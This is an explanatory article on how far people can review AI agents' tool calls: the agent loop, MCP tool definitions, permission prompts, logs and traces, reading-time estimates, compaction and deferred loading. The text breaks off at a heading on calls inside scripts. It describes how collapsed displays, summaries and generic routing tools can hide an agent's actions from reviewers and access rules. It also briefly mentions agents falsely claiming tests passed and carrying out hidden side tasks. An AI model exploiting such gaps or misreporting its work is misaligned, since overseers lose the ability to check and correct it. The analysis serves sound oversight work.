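# Human review of AI agents' tool calls in long contexts

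## What does an AI agent send, receive and do at each step?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly sending text to a language model and acting on the replies. People use agents to write software, search the web, answer email and update business records. The model only produces text, so for each action it writes a *tool call*, a structured instruction to run one tool (a function such as "delete a file") with given arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool.

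Human review of tool calls means that a person checks what an agent is about to do or has already done. The person may check a single call before it runs, the work at the end, or the records of many runs months later. Designers of agents rely on this review. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to outside services, and its specification *Tools* (2026) states that a human should always be able to refuse a call. How much that protects anyone depends on what information the human has, which depends on how the agent works.

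### The loop

The *harness* is the program around the model. It builds the messages to the model, runs the tools and shows the user what happens. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Anthropic makes this distinction itself. A *request* is everything the harness sends to the model for one step.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. In outline it goes like this:

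1. The harness builds a request and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with text for the user, or with one or more tool calls.
3. If there are tool calls, the harness runs them and collects what each tool returns (the *tool result*).
4. The harness adds the calls and results to the history, builds the next request from it, and goes back to the start.

The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool calls. That reply is a message to the user, such as "I added the file you asked for". To the user, the exchange looks like one question and one answer, although the harness may have repeated the cycle many times.

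According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own". Between steps 2 and 3, the call exists only as text, so the harness can stop there and ask a person to review it before it runs.

That gap is sometimes missing because Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. For these tools, the harness usually receives the call and its result together, after the tool has run.

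### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user types "Delete budget_2024.csv, we don't need it any more", and the harness has one tool to offer. The model learns of the tool from a *tool definition*: a name, a description and a schema of the parameters. Here is an invented one in JSON, a common text format for structured data, following the layout in OpenAI's *Function calling*:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
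  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Deletes one file from the project folder.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string", "description": "File to delete" }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The model replies with a call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "delete_file",
  "arguments": "{\"path\": \"budget_2024.csv\"}"
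}
```

The backslashes are there because the arguments are themselves a piece of JSON inside a string. With one short argument they are a nuisance. When the argument is an entire script, they make the raw text hard going. The harness unpacks the string, runs its delete function on that path, and wraps up whatever the function returns:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_1",
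  "output": "Deleted budget_2024.csv"
}
```

The shared `call_id` ties the result to its call, which matters as soon as one reply contains several calls. Now the harness sends the next request, with the definition, the call and the result all inside (the dots stand for text already shown):

```json
{
  "instructions": "You help with office files. ...",
  "tools": [
    { "type": "function", "name": "delete_file", ... }
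  ],
  "input": [
    { "role": "user",
      "content": "Delete budget_2024.csv, we don't need it any more." },
    { "type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_1", ... },
    { "type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1", ... }
  ]
}
```

This time the model replies with a sentence for the user, and the loop ends.

The tool's definition specifies little about what the tool does. "Deletes" could mean that the file goes to a recycle bin or that it is permanently erased. That depends on the tool's code, which the model never receives; it gets only the schema and the result, as Anthropic notes. A reviewer who reads the same request can't tell either. OpenAI advises developers to ask whether an intern could use the function correctly with only what the model gets, and one could ask the same about a reviewer.

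The format also doesn't force a description to match its tool. One of Bolin's sample definitions is for a weather tool named `get-forecast`, which takes a latitude and a longitude, but its description is "Get weather alerts for a US state", presumably copied from a neighbouring tool. The mistake is harmless in a blog post, but in a live tool list it could mislead both the model and the reviewer. Tool results can also be wrong. "Deleted budget_2024.csv" is a string that the tool's code returned, and a badly written tool could return it without deleting anything.

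### What else a request contains

Real requests contain much more than this one. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of its *sandbox*, the restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, and rules for when to ask the user's permission. It can then add instructions from a configuration file and standing instructions from several other places, and it always adds a note of the current folder and command shell. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of weight). The note about the folder has the role "user" even though the harness wrote it, so text labeled "user" in a record was not necessarily typed by a person.

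OpenAI's server converts the JSON into the prompt that the model reads. It puts its own system message at the front and writes the tool definitions in a syntax on which OpenAI trained the model. A harness that stores every request therefore records what it contributed to the prompt, but not the prompt's exact wording. The harness also can't read some of what it stores, because OpenAI encrypts the model's reasoning by default before returning it. The harness sends this encrypted reasoning back with the next request.

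### Why the harness sends the history again each time

The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole history again at every step. If the second request in the example had contained only the result, "Deleted budget_2024.csv", the model would have had no record of who wanted the file deleted or why. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* documents this for Claude. It also says that developers can write the earlier "assistant" messages in a request themselves, so a reviewer can't assume that the model produced them.

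Someone who wants to know why a model produced a given tool call needs the request as the harness sent it, which may differ from the conversation the user remembers.

Some providers can store the conversation instead. Anthropic began a beta test of this option, called "message threads", on 2 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The harness then sends only what is new, and Anthropic deletes the thread no more than an hour after its last use. The model still has no memory of its own, and a run is harder to reconstruct from outgoing traffic because no single message contains the full history. OpenAI has a comparable option, but Codex did not use it when Bolin wrote. He says this was mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data.

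In Codex, each new request normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one and adds to the end. This keeps costs down because the provider can reuse its earlier computation for as long as the beginning of the text stays the same. When a user changes the approval settings halfway through, Codex keeps the old rules in place and appends a message with the new ones, so a person reading the request later finds both sets and has to notice which came last. Since 22 September 2026, Anthropic has let developers, again in beta, put a tool definition inside a message partway through a conversation, so the list of tools at the top may not include every tool the model could call.

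The history grows until it nearly fills the model's *context window*, the most text the model can take in for one request. The harness then replaces older history with a summary, a step called *compaction*.

### How one connection adds many tools

Some tools are built into the harness. Others come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A company that wants agents to use its service writes an MCP *server*, a program that offers tools to any harness that supports the standard.

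In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the harness next sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns an array of definitions, each with a name, a description and an input schema much like the one for `delete_file`. The harness merges the arrays from all connected servers into one registry for the model. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness looks up the tool's server and forwards the call to it.

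The user chooses which server to connect, and the server's author decides how many tools come with it. The server for an issue tracker, the software in which a team records bugs and tasks, might have separate tools to search, open, edit, assign, label, comment on, close and reopen issues, with a similar set for projects and another for user accounts. One connection can therefore add dozens of tools. The harness includes all their definitions in every request unless it uses *deferred loading*, which leaves them out until the model searches for them.

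The registry can also change after the user has connected a server, because the server may add or alter tools and notify the harness, which then typically fetches the new list. Two servers may also each offer a tool named `search`. The specification recommends adding a prefix to tell them apart, but warns against using the server's name as the prefix, since two servers can share a name. A tool's definition may also include a separate display title, so the label on the screen may differ from the name the model used.

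The sandbox in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If a server's author set none, the user's refusal may be the only way to stop a model's call from taking effect.

### The permission prompt

A *permission prompt* is a dialog in which the user allows or refuses one tool call before it runs. To be useful, it must show the tool's name and arguments. In the example, it would show `delete_file` and `budget_2024.csv`, with buttons to allow or refuse the call. The user can't tell from the name and argument whether another copy of the file exists or whether the deletion is reversible.

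The MCP specification leaves the design of confirmation prompts to the harness. It says applications should make clear which tools the model can use, signal when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts "for operations". A later passage recommends confirmation only for "sensitive operations", without defining them. Harnesses should also show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, to prevent data leaks, and should log tool usage for audit. All of these clauses use "should", which marks a recommendation in a technical standard, so a harness that never asks the user anything can still conform.

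### The log and the trace

A *log* is the complete record of every request, call, result and message in a run. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, with one JSON object per line. This is close to a complete log, which would also include the system prompt and tool definitions as they were at each step, because the model's reply depended on them too.

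A *trace* is the part or version of the log that an interface shows to a person. For the deletion, the log has the JSON objects above, backslashes included. The trace in a chat window might be a single grey line, "Deleted 1 file", which expands when the user clicks on it. A dashboard for engineers might show the same call as a bar on a timeline. Both are traces of one log, and they leave out different things. (Software engineers often use "trace" for the timed record itself. Anthropic uses the verb in that way for a feature of October 2026 that exports records of requests to monitoring software. Here the word always means what an interface shows.)

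Even a complete log records only text, such as what a tool returned, and not the state of the disk afterwards. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, so the closing message may be the least important thing a run leaves behind.

### Three people who review

The *user who approves a call* sees it before it runs and can still prevent harm. However, they are in the middle of other work and usually have only the approval prompt to judge whether the call is safe. For a `delete_file` call, they must recognise the file name and know whether anyone still needs the file.

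The *user who checks the finished work* may be the same person an hour later, now asking whether the result is right. This user has a closing message, a trace and the work itself, which is the most useful of the three. The closing message shows only that the loop has ended. If it reports a deletion, the user can open the folder to check, and should probably check the neighbouring files too. An analysis of sales figures or a change to a large program cannot be checked so quickly, and the user may have to work back through the trace to see how the agent arrived at it.

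An *auditor* examines many runs, often for the company that built or deployed the agent, to determine whether any went wrong. The auditor did not watch the runs and usually has only the logs. The call that deletes `budget_2024.csv` looks the same in those logs whether or not the user asked for it. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to find the user's message, which may be much earlier in the history, and do the same for every other run.

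## How much text would a reviewer have to read?

The message that explains a deletion may be thousands of words above the call in the log. Developers measure such distances in *tokens*, the units in which a model reads text, each about three-quarters of an English word. Most of a request's length comes from the tool definitions, which grow with every server the user connects, and the history, which grows with every step.

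### The size of tool definitions

Atlassian's undated post *MCP Compression* counts about 17,600 tokens of definitions for the 94 tools in GitHub's MCP server, and roughly 10,000 for Atlassian's own server. A user who connects several large servers can easily reach 30,000 tokens of tool descriptions in every request.

Other companies give larger numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) describes five servers with 58 tools whose definitions take about 55,000 tokens. GitHub accounts for 26,000 of those and the workplace chat service Slack for 21,000. Anthropic had also seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work before it trimmed them. At the payments company PayPal, Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026) found in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* that the definitions of more than 2,000 tools took 140,200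 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window, before the user had typed anything.

The published counts differ, sometimes by a factor of ten. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), which draws on three public audits, puts Slack's 10 to 15 tools at about 2,000 tokens. The last column below shows each total divided by the number of tools.

| Tools counted | Number | Tokens | Tokens per tool | Source |
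|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 94 | 17,600 | 190 | Atlassian, undated |
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Slack | 10–15 | 2,000 | 130–200 | *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, April 2026 |
| All of PayPal's | 2,000+ | 140,200 | about 70 | Saha and colleagues, August 2026 |

Part of the spread probably reflects real differences. A tool with a dozen optional parameters needs a longer definition than one with a single file name, and servers change. GitHub's had 44 tools when Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues tested it for *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026). Models also differ in how they cut text into tokens. Some published figures come from worked examples rather than measurements. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), for instance, assigns 55,000 tokens to an 80-tool GitHub server,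 three times Atlassian's count for a longer list.

### An error in the counting

Claude Code's `/context` command shows how much of the context window each part of the request takes up. For a time it badly overstated the share of MCP tools. It reported 45,018 tokens for XcodeBuildMCP, a server of about 60 tools for building Apple software, while counting all the tools at once gave 15,282.

The command measured each tool separately and added up the results. For each tool, it sent Anthropic's counting service a dummy request containing only that tool. The count also included some wrapping and the general tool-use instructions that Anthropic adds to any request with tools. A real request contains these once, but the sum included them about 60 times. In a test with two trivial tools, one tool alone came to 587 tokens and the two together came to 672, so the second tool added 85. The command reported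 1,167 tokens for the pair.

By 22 January 2026 Anthropic appeared to have fixed the error, and the command then reported 12,600 tokens for a version of the server with more tools. Until then, a user who checked the display would have thought this one server filled more than a fifth of a 200,000-token window.

Nothing on the screen looked wrong, which is typical of such errors. Alier Forment and colleagues made a different one when comparing coding agents. A mistyped setting caused GitHub to refuse every call from one server, yet the run cost a normal amount and its record contained no error. The cause appeared only in the agent's closing message. Before correcting the mistake, they had calculated that over 40% of the money spent on MCP runs was wasted. The corrected figure was 12.9%.

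### How requests grow

Let S be the number of tokens in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a request), T the number in the tool definitions, and d the number of new tokens that each step adds to the history. If the harness sends everything each time and never compacts, then

```
request at step n          =  S + T + n·d
all requests up to step n  =  n·(S + T) + d·n·(n + 1)/2
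```

The second line follows from the first by addition. The prompt and definitions appear in all n requests. The text from the first step also appears in n requests, the text from the second in n − 1, and so on down to the last step, whose text appears once. The counts for the steps add up to n(n + 1)/2.

If S + T is 25,000 tokens, d is 1,500 and the run takes 100 steps, the last request holds 25,000 + 150,000 = 175,000 tokens. All the requests together hold about 10.1 million tokens, of which 2.5 million are prompt and definitions and about 7.6 million are history. At 200 steps, the last request would nearly double to 325,000 tokens, but the total would reach about 35 million.

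To turn tokens into hours, one needs a reading speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and arrived at 238 words a minute for adults reading English non-fiction silently. (The commonly quoted 300 is too high, he argues.) At that speed:

- The last request, about 131,000 words, takes 9.2 hours to read once.
- The new text from one step, about 1,100 words, takes 4.7 minutes.
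- All 10.1 million tokens would take about 530 hours, though nobody would have a reason to read them all.

Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to Brysbaert. At that rate, the last request would take 7 to 12.5 hours to read. Brysbaert also cites evidence that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, the last request would take over two hours.

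These studies used ordinary prose. Code and JSON break into more tokens per word, so the true word count is lower, but people probably read them more slowly. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and is best treated as an order of magnitude.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

The best check is *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, collected from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. On steps where the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex, so 1,500 is slightly low as an average. The median step was shorter, with about 875 tokens of fresh input. *TokTier* (2026) reports a median of 3,800 new characters per model call, roughly 600 words, for a public set of runs in which the agent worked without a person.

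The assumed total of 25,000 tokens for S + T is close to one developer's measurement. *MCP Schema Bloat and System Prompt Tax*, a post on a personal website, gives 25,450 tokens for Codex with one large MCP server connected. Without that server, the starting size was about 8,500 tokens.

A session of a hundred steps is long but not rare. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected averaged more than 80 steps, and in one out of ten the agent took at least 135 steps that followed a tool result rather than a new message from the user. The median session had 15 such steps. For a run of 16 steps, the formula gives a last request of 49,000 tokens, which would still take more than two and a half hours to read.

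The formula also leaves out compaction. In this data, 9.7% of sessions were compacted at least once, and their later requests were shorter than the formula predicts. At the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens of earlier text, which would take a person more than six hours to read.

The agents worked much faster than a reviewer could read. The average step took about 28 seconds, 11.5 for the model and 16.8 for the tools, so an agent would complete ten more steps in the 4.7 minutes a reviewer needs for one step of the example. The pauses between tasks are too short for the reviewer to catch up. The median wait before the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and the user spent part of that time typing. A reviewer could read about 330 words in 1.4 minutes, or about half of the fresh input from one median step.

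All of this comes from the researchers' own use of coding agents, so other groups may differ. Log length also depends on the type of task. *SearchAuditor* (2026) covers 1,243 logs of agents that searched the web and failed to find the right answer. These logs average 65,100 tokens, and the longest has 476,600. *IdeaTrail* (2026) covers 1,170 logs of agents that looked for scientific research ideas, and 98.5% of them exceed 64,000 tokens. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports shorter logs, with a median of 3,600 tokens for τ-bench, a test in which agents handle airline and shop customers, and 27,800 for SHADE-Arena, where some of the agents carry out a hidden side task. Both medians exclude system prompts.

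| Logs | Typical length in tokens | Time to read once | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench customer service | 3,600 (median) | 11 minutes | *Write Once, Check Many* |
| SHADE-Arena | 27,800 (median) | 1.5 hours | *Write Once, Check Many* |
| Failed web searches | 65,100 (mean) | 3.4 hours | *SearchAuditor* |
| Research ideas | 116,200 (mean) | 6.1 hours | *IdeaTrail* |

The reading times use the same conversion as before. The last row counts the full JSON records. The message text alone averages about 79,000 tokens, so a good display could hide roughly a third of each record.

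The total amount of text is far too large for an auditor to read. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 252,557 sessions collected in six weeks from Claude Code and from OpenClaw, an agent that people use for messages, scheduling and other office work. Even if each session took only 11 minutes to read, like the customer-service logs in the table, one person would need about 46,000 hours, or more than 20 working years, to read them all. Min and colleagues judged a review of every session too costly, even with a model as the reader.

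Failed runs, which most need review, may also produce the longest logs. Alier Forment and colleagues gave every agent the same six operations on GitHub and checked the results in the repository. The median completed run sent 81,510 tokens across all its requests, and the median failed run sent 181,806. This was a single task, but runs that go wrong often contain retries and detours, so the pattern is plausible elsewhere.

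### Why length is only part of the difficulty

Most of the text that a harness sends repeats earlier requests, and a reviewer can skip the repeats. In the worked example, the last request contains everything in the 99 before it, so 98% of the 10.1 million tokens are copies. Similarly, in real data, Zhu and colleagues counted 54.9 billion input tokens, of which only about 430 million (less than 1%) were new text from users or tools.

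A reviewer can skim much of what remains. In the failed web searches, tool results made up three-quarters of the text, and many web pages need only a glance. But some repeated text needs checking. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that fetches the transcript of a two-hour meeting and attaches it to a customer record. The transcript enters the history twice, first as a tool result and then as an argument that the model has copied out, which can add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic warns that models may make mistakes when they copy large documents, and a reviewer would have to compare the two copies to find them.

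Skipping repeated text also doesn't help when the meaning of a call depends on something far back in the history. Here is an invented case, shortened to the calls that matter:

```
step 12   write_file    tidy.sh   "delete every .csv file in $FOLDER"
step 47   edit_file     settings  FOLDER changes from "temp" to "reports"
step 80   run_command   ./tidy.sh
```

A permission prompt at step 80 would show `./tidy.sh`, a short command with a harmless-looking name. The reviewer has to know what the script contains, which is in the log at step 12, and which folder it will empty, which depends on a settings change at step 47. At 1,500 tokens a step, there are about 100,000 tokens between the writing of the script and its use, which would take more than five hours to read. A reviewer had no reason to object to step 12, when the folder was `temp`, and the change at step 47 looks routine.

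A text search for `tidy.sh` would find steps 12 and 80 but miss step 47, because that call doesn't contain the script's name. To be sure of the outcome, the reviewer has to look for anything between steps 12 and 80 that could have changed the script or its settings. Opening the current versions of both files would be quicker, but an auditor working months later may have only the log.

A reviewer sometimes has to confirm that an agent did not do something. For example, one behaviour Min and colleagues looked for was an agent claiming that the tests passed when it had not run any. The sentence "All tests pass" looks the same whether it is true or false, so the reviewer has to read the earlier steps to establish that none of them ran the tests, or that the last test run came before the final change to the code.

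Several agents may also work at the same time. Some harnesses let an agent start *sub-agents*, each with its own context. If three agents each add 1,500 tokens a step, a reviewer has to read for 14 minutes every round to keep up. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) used teams of coding agents in its experiments, and one run sent about 186 million tokens. Only 13 million of them were new, but a person would need around 680 hours to read even those.

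A reviewer may not have all the logs either. Alier Forment and colleagues routed the agents' traffic through their own program, partly because the work of sub-agents could otherwise have gone unrecorded. When there are several agents, the distant step may also have been taken by a different agent from the one under review. If one agent changes the folder in the settings while a second runs `tidy.sh`, the files deleted depend on which happened first, and the reviewer has to compare the times in two logs to find out.

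## What does the user not see?

Most users read the trace instead of the log, and the trace contains only what the harness's developers chose to display. The developers also choose what goes into each request to the model, so text can be missing from the screen, the model's context, or both.

### Tool descriptions

A permission prompt can leave out the tool's description, even though the model chose the tool partly because of it. Users may have to look for the description on a settings page, which may not show all of it. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, could see only part of the long tool descriptions from Notion, a service for notes and documents. In the Cursor forum thread *Notion MCP Tools Descriptions Incomplete/Truncated in Cursor, Causing Function Malfunctions*, the user asked whether Cursor limited the descriptions' length, and the reply attributed part of the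 problem to a display bug.

When text appears shortened on the screen, the user can't tell from the display alone whether the model received the full text or the shortened version. A user who suspects it was the shortened version has to find the actual request sent to the model.

Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked tool calls, which the user can still approve. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 30 October 2026 it has rejected the approval if the user can't read the full call, even if that's only because the terminal window is too short.

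### File names replaced by counts

Until early 2026, Claude Code listed the files the agent read. Anthropic then collapsed the list into a count, such as "Read 3 files", and did the same for searches. Many users objected on the forum Hacker News. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied there at length as bcherny.

The objections were mostly about steering the agent. One user had often noticed from the file names that the agent lacked context, and had interrupted to supply it. A chief technology officer wrote that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business, and that he saw an agent go to the wrong ones at least once a day. He wanted to check the first few seconds of a run and then turn to something else. Others asked how knowing the number of files would help anyone.

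Cherny defended the new display by arguing that runs had become too long for the old one. He wrote that early versions of Claude Code could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, while the current model often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had complained of being overwhelmed, and a terminal has little space. Anthropic had tried the new display internally for over a month, and most users preferred it. He conceded that it had "missed the mark" for some.

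He responded by changing "verbose mode" to show the file paths, while the keyboard shortcut Ctrl+O would show the model's reasoning and the output of sub-agents. Several users didn't realise that the mode had changed and rejected it as too verbose. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. One user found that Ctrl+O expanded only the last four messages and that seeing the rest required another shortcut.

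On 17 February, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that shows the current file under the file count while the agent is reading. The name disappears when the agent finishes. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the documentation of an unofficial patch, points out that Claude Code still has the names at that point but stops displaying them. The patch restores them. Without it, a user who wasn't watching can see how many files the agent read, but not which ones.

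In January, Cursor also failed to show which files its agent had read, apparently by accident. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a user reported lines that showed only "Read", and the reply confirmed that the file name disappeared once the agent finished reading.

### Is a full trace unreadable?

A user can't keep up with everything the agent reads, however it is displayed, because the agent adds new text several times faster than a person can read it.

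File names are much shorter than file contents. If each of 80 steps had one line of ten words, the trace for the whole session would be 800 words long and take 3.4 minutes to read. Cherny's argument therefore supports hiding the contents of files but gives little reason to hide their names.

A better argument for showing only a count is that routine lines bury important ones. If the agent reads 60 files and deletes one, the deletion is easier to spot in a short trace. Close supervision also becomes less useful as models improve, because reviewers find fewer reasons to refuse. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison that when Claude Code first came out, she read every permission prompt extremely carefully and often refused.

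Cherny called the general approach "progressive disclosure", which means showing the most relevant information first and letting users open the rest. This works only if the short version gives users a reason to look further. "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent read the right files or the wrong ones, so a user whose agent read the wrong files has no cue to check their names. "Deleted 1 file" at least gives the user a reason to check.

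Neither side of the dispute had measured how many mistakes users caught. Anthropic's evidence was that most users preferred the new display, which doesn't show that they caught as many mistakes with it. The objectors were people who cared enough to write, and they gave examples of agents wasting time rather than doing damage. Studies of how people read traces, which come later, are better evidence.

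The default display matters most to people who use a screen reader. They can't glance at a fuller display and skip most of it, so if the only choices are a count and a long, detailed list, neither is much use to them.

### What the MCP specification requires

Claude Code's file reader is a built-in tool, so the MCP specification doesn't apply to it. For tools from MCP servers, the specification recommends what users should see, and in one place it appears to require more.

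The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". (A host is the application that contains the harness.) According to the same page, words such as "must" and "should" have their binding technical meaning only in capital letters, so this lower-case "must" is not binding in that sense. The page also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. The table lists these principles beside the clauses that do use capitals.

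| What the user would get | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| A way to refuse tool calls | SHOULD | recommendation |
| A display of which tools the model has | SHOULD | recommendation |
| A sign that a tool is running | SHOULD | recommendation |
| The inputs, before the call | SHOULD | recommendation |
| Consent before any tool runs | must | principle, not binding |
| An understanding of what each tool does | should | principle, not binding |

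A list of tool names without descriptions would probably satisfy the clause on displaying tools. The clauses on inputs and confirmation apply before a call. For the period after it, there is a recommendation to log tool usage and a principle, worded with a lower-case "should", favouring clear interfaces for reviewing activities. A harness could therefore show every argument in a prompt, reduce the finished calls to "Used 3 tools", and still follow every recommendation in the table.

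A tool's *annotations* can determine whether the user sees a prompt before the tool runs. These are labels that a server's author uses to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a harness might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask for confirmation of a destructive one. The Model Context Protocol tools page requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But if the user trusts a server whose author mislabeled a tool, a call to that tool may run without a prompt.

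Some sessions can't show the user an approval prompt. A software project can include a file that lists MCP servers, and Claude Code normally asks the user before connecting to them. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can't ask in cloud sessions or in runs started by another program, so it loads the servers anyway. A user who wants to block a server in these cases has to do so in the settings beforehand.

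### Where shortened material goes

The text discussed so far was missing only from the screen, but harnesses also remove text from the model's context to save money and stay within the context window. The removed text may be gone for good, kept in the log but not in the trace, or held only by the company that runs the model, and the difference matters a great deal to a reviewer.

| Technique | What the model no longer receives | Where a reviewer might find it |
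|---|---|---|
| Compaction | older history | the log, if the harness keeps the full history |
| Result stubs | the contents of old tool results | a separate store, or nowhere |
| Deferred loading | definitions of tools it hasn't searched for | the server, if they haven't changed |
| Scripts | results that pass from one tool to the next | the harness's record of calls, if it keeps one |
| Sub-agents | the steps behind a sub-agent's answer | the sub-agent's own log |

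Hidden reasoning is different, because the model does produce and use the text while the user can't read it.

### Stubs and summaries

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could vary how the history shrinks. Their most complete version works in stages:

1. The harness keeps the system prompt, the task description and at least the last two turns word for word. Only the text in between can shrink.
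2. When the history reaches a first limit, the harness takes each bulky tool result from this middle part, saves it outside the context, and puts a short *stub* in its place.
3. If the history still exceeds a second, higher limit, the harness asks the model to summarise the oldest events and replaces them with the summary. This is compaction.

The model can call a tool named `recall_event` to get a saved result back.

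The earlier example of `tidy.sh` shows the effect. The agent changed the script's target folder from `temp` to `reports` at step 47 and ran the script at step 80. Suppose it also read the settings file at step 50. A stub might change that entry as follows (the wording is invented):

```
before   read_file settings  ->  FOLDER=reports, LANG=en, ... (400 lines)
after    read_file settings  ->  [Result removed. Stored as event 50.]
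```

A reviewer can still tell that the agent read the settings file, but not what it found there. Reading it again may not help, because someone may have changed the file since. A web page or the output of a test can be even harder to recover.

In Fan and colleagues' simplest version with stubs, the harness discards the original results, while other versions save them. The study tested these versions with four models on two sets of programming tasks. The models rarely used `recall_event`, and having it did not make them more accurate. A developer who cares only about success and cost could reasonably conclude that the saved copies are not worth keeping, but an auditor would want them because they may be the only evidence of what the model read.

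Compaction can hide more than stubs because it also replaces the calls themselves. After compaction, the request at step 80 might begin like this:

```
Summary of earlier work: wrote tidy.sh to clear out old .csv
files and updated the project settings.
```

The summary is accurate, but it no longer includes the folder's name. Someone who reads only this request can't tell which files `./tidy.sh` will delete. The model didn't have the name either, which matters if an auditor asks whether it deleted the reports on purpose. The auditor needs the full history to find the folder's name and the shortened request to confirm that the model didn't have it.

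Users' instructions can also lose their exact wording. Fan and colleagues' harness protects the original task description, but a user may add "leave the reports folder alone" at step 30 of a longer conversation. Under the same rules, the harness could summarise that message. If the summary omitted the instruction, the user would still see it on the screen and assume that the model had it.

Claude Code appears to keep the full history on disk after compaction. Its January 2026 changelog lists a fix for a bug that made a resumed session load the full history instead of the summary, which would have been impossible if the history were gone. A user who leaves a long conversation may also return to a summarised one. Since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has prepared a summary of idle conversations of more than 200,000 tokens in the VS Code editor and Anthropic's desktop app. It uses the summary for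 the next message if the provider's stored computation has expired.

Users can sometimes tell from the trace that compaction has occurred. One user in the Hacker News discussion watched for times when the agent searched a whole directory tree for information it had before compaction, and then pressed Esc to stop it. He could do this only because he could see what the agent was searching for. AgentClick, an interface that a later section describes, lets users review the compaction summary itself.

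Shortening the context doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount to read. Fan and colleagues found that it let runs continue that would otherwise have stopped at the limit, so the log can get longer even though each request is shorter.

### Tools the model has to search for

With deferred loading, the harness gives the model a search tool in place of most tool definitions. Anthropic's documentation describes how this works in its toolkit for building agents, where it is on by default. The model starts with a brief summary of what is available. Each search loads the full definitions of up to five tools, which stay in the context until the harness compacts the messages in which the model found them. A run might look like this:

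```
step 1    built-in tools only
step 20   model searches "create issue"  ->  up to 5 tools added
step 60   compaction                     ->  those tools dropped
step 75   model searches "close issue"   ->  up to 5 tools added
```

The five tools in an agent's context at step 75 may not be the same five as at step 20. To understand why the agent deleted an issue when it could have archived it, a reviewer has to know whether the archiving tool was in the context at that step. That depends on the agent's tool searches, which are in the log if the harness records them. Since January 2026, Claude Code's trace has shown a search result as a brief notification instead of as part of the conversation. If the log has only the tools' names, the reviewer may be unable to recover the definitions the agent saw, because a server can change a definition after the user has approved the tool.

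Loading only the relevant tool definitions can save many tokens. Model Context Protocol's guidance for harness developers gives an example in which definitions shrink from 150,000 tokens to about 2,000. Anthropic says that the definitions of 50 tools take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, and that models choose tools less accurately when more than 30 to 50 are loaded. A request with five relevant definitions is also easier for a reviewer to read than one with 90, but it no longer shows everything the agent could have done. To see that, the reviewer needs the whole catalogue, which can contain 10,000 tools in Anthropic's system.

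The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes how Amazon's Prime Video uses this approach and concludes that it moves the work of managing tools without removing it. Someone has to assign tools to categories, and the model has trouble choosing if the categories overlap. Some harnesses also mishandle notices that tools have changed, so the catalogue they search may be out of date.

Deferred loading can also disguise the name of a tool. Changing the list of definitions halfway through a run makes the provider repeat earlier computation, so the MCP guidance suggests that harnesses could route every call through one fixed tool. A deletion would then look like this:

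```
without the fixed tool   delete_file   path: budget_2024.csv
with the fixed tool      call_tool     name: delete_file

args: { path: budget_2024.csv }
```

A rule that asks for confirmation whenever the agent calls `delete_file` would miss a deletion made through `call_tool` unless it also checked the arguments. An auditor who counted calls by tool name would find only `call_tool`. The gateway from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, restores the real tool name before applying access rules. The harness's log may still have the general name, so the logs on the two sides of the gateway may not match.

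### Calls inside scripts

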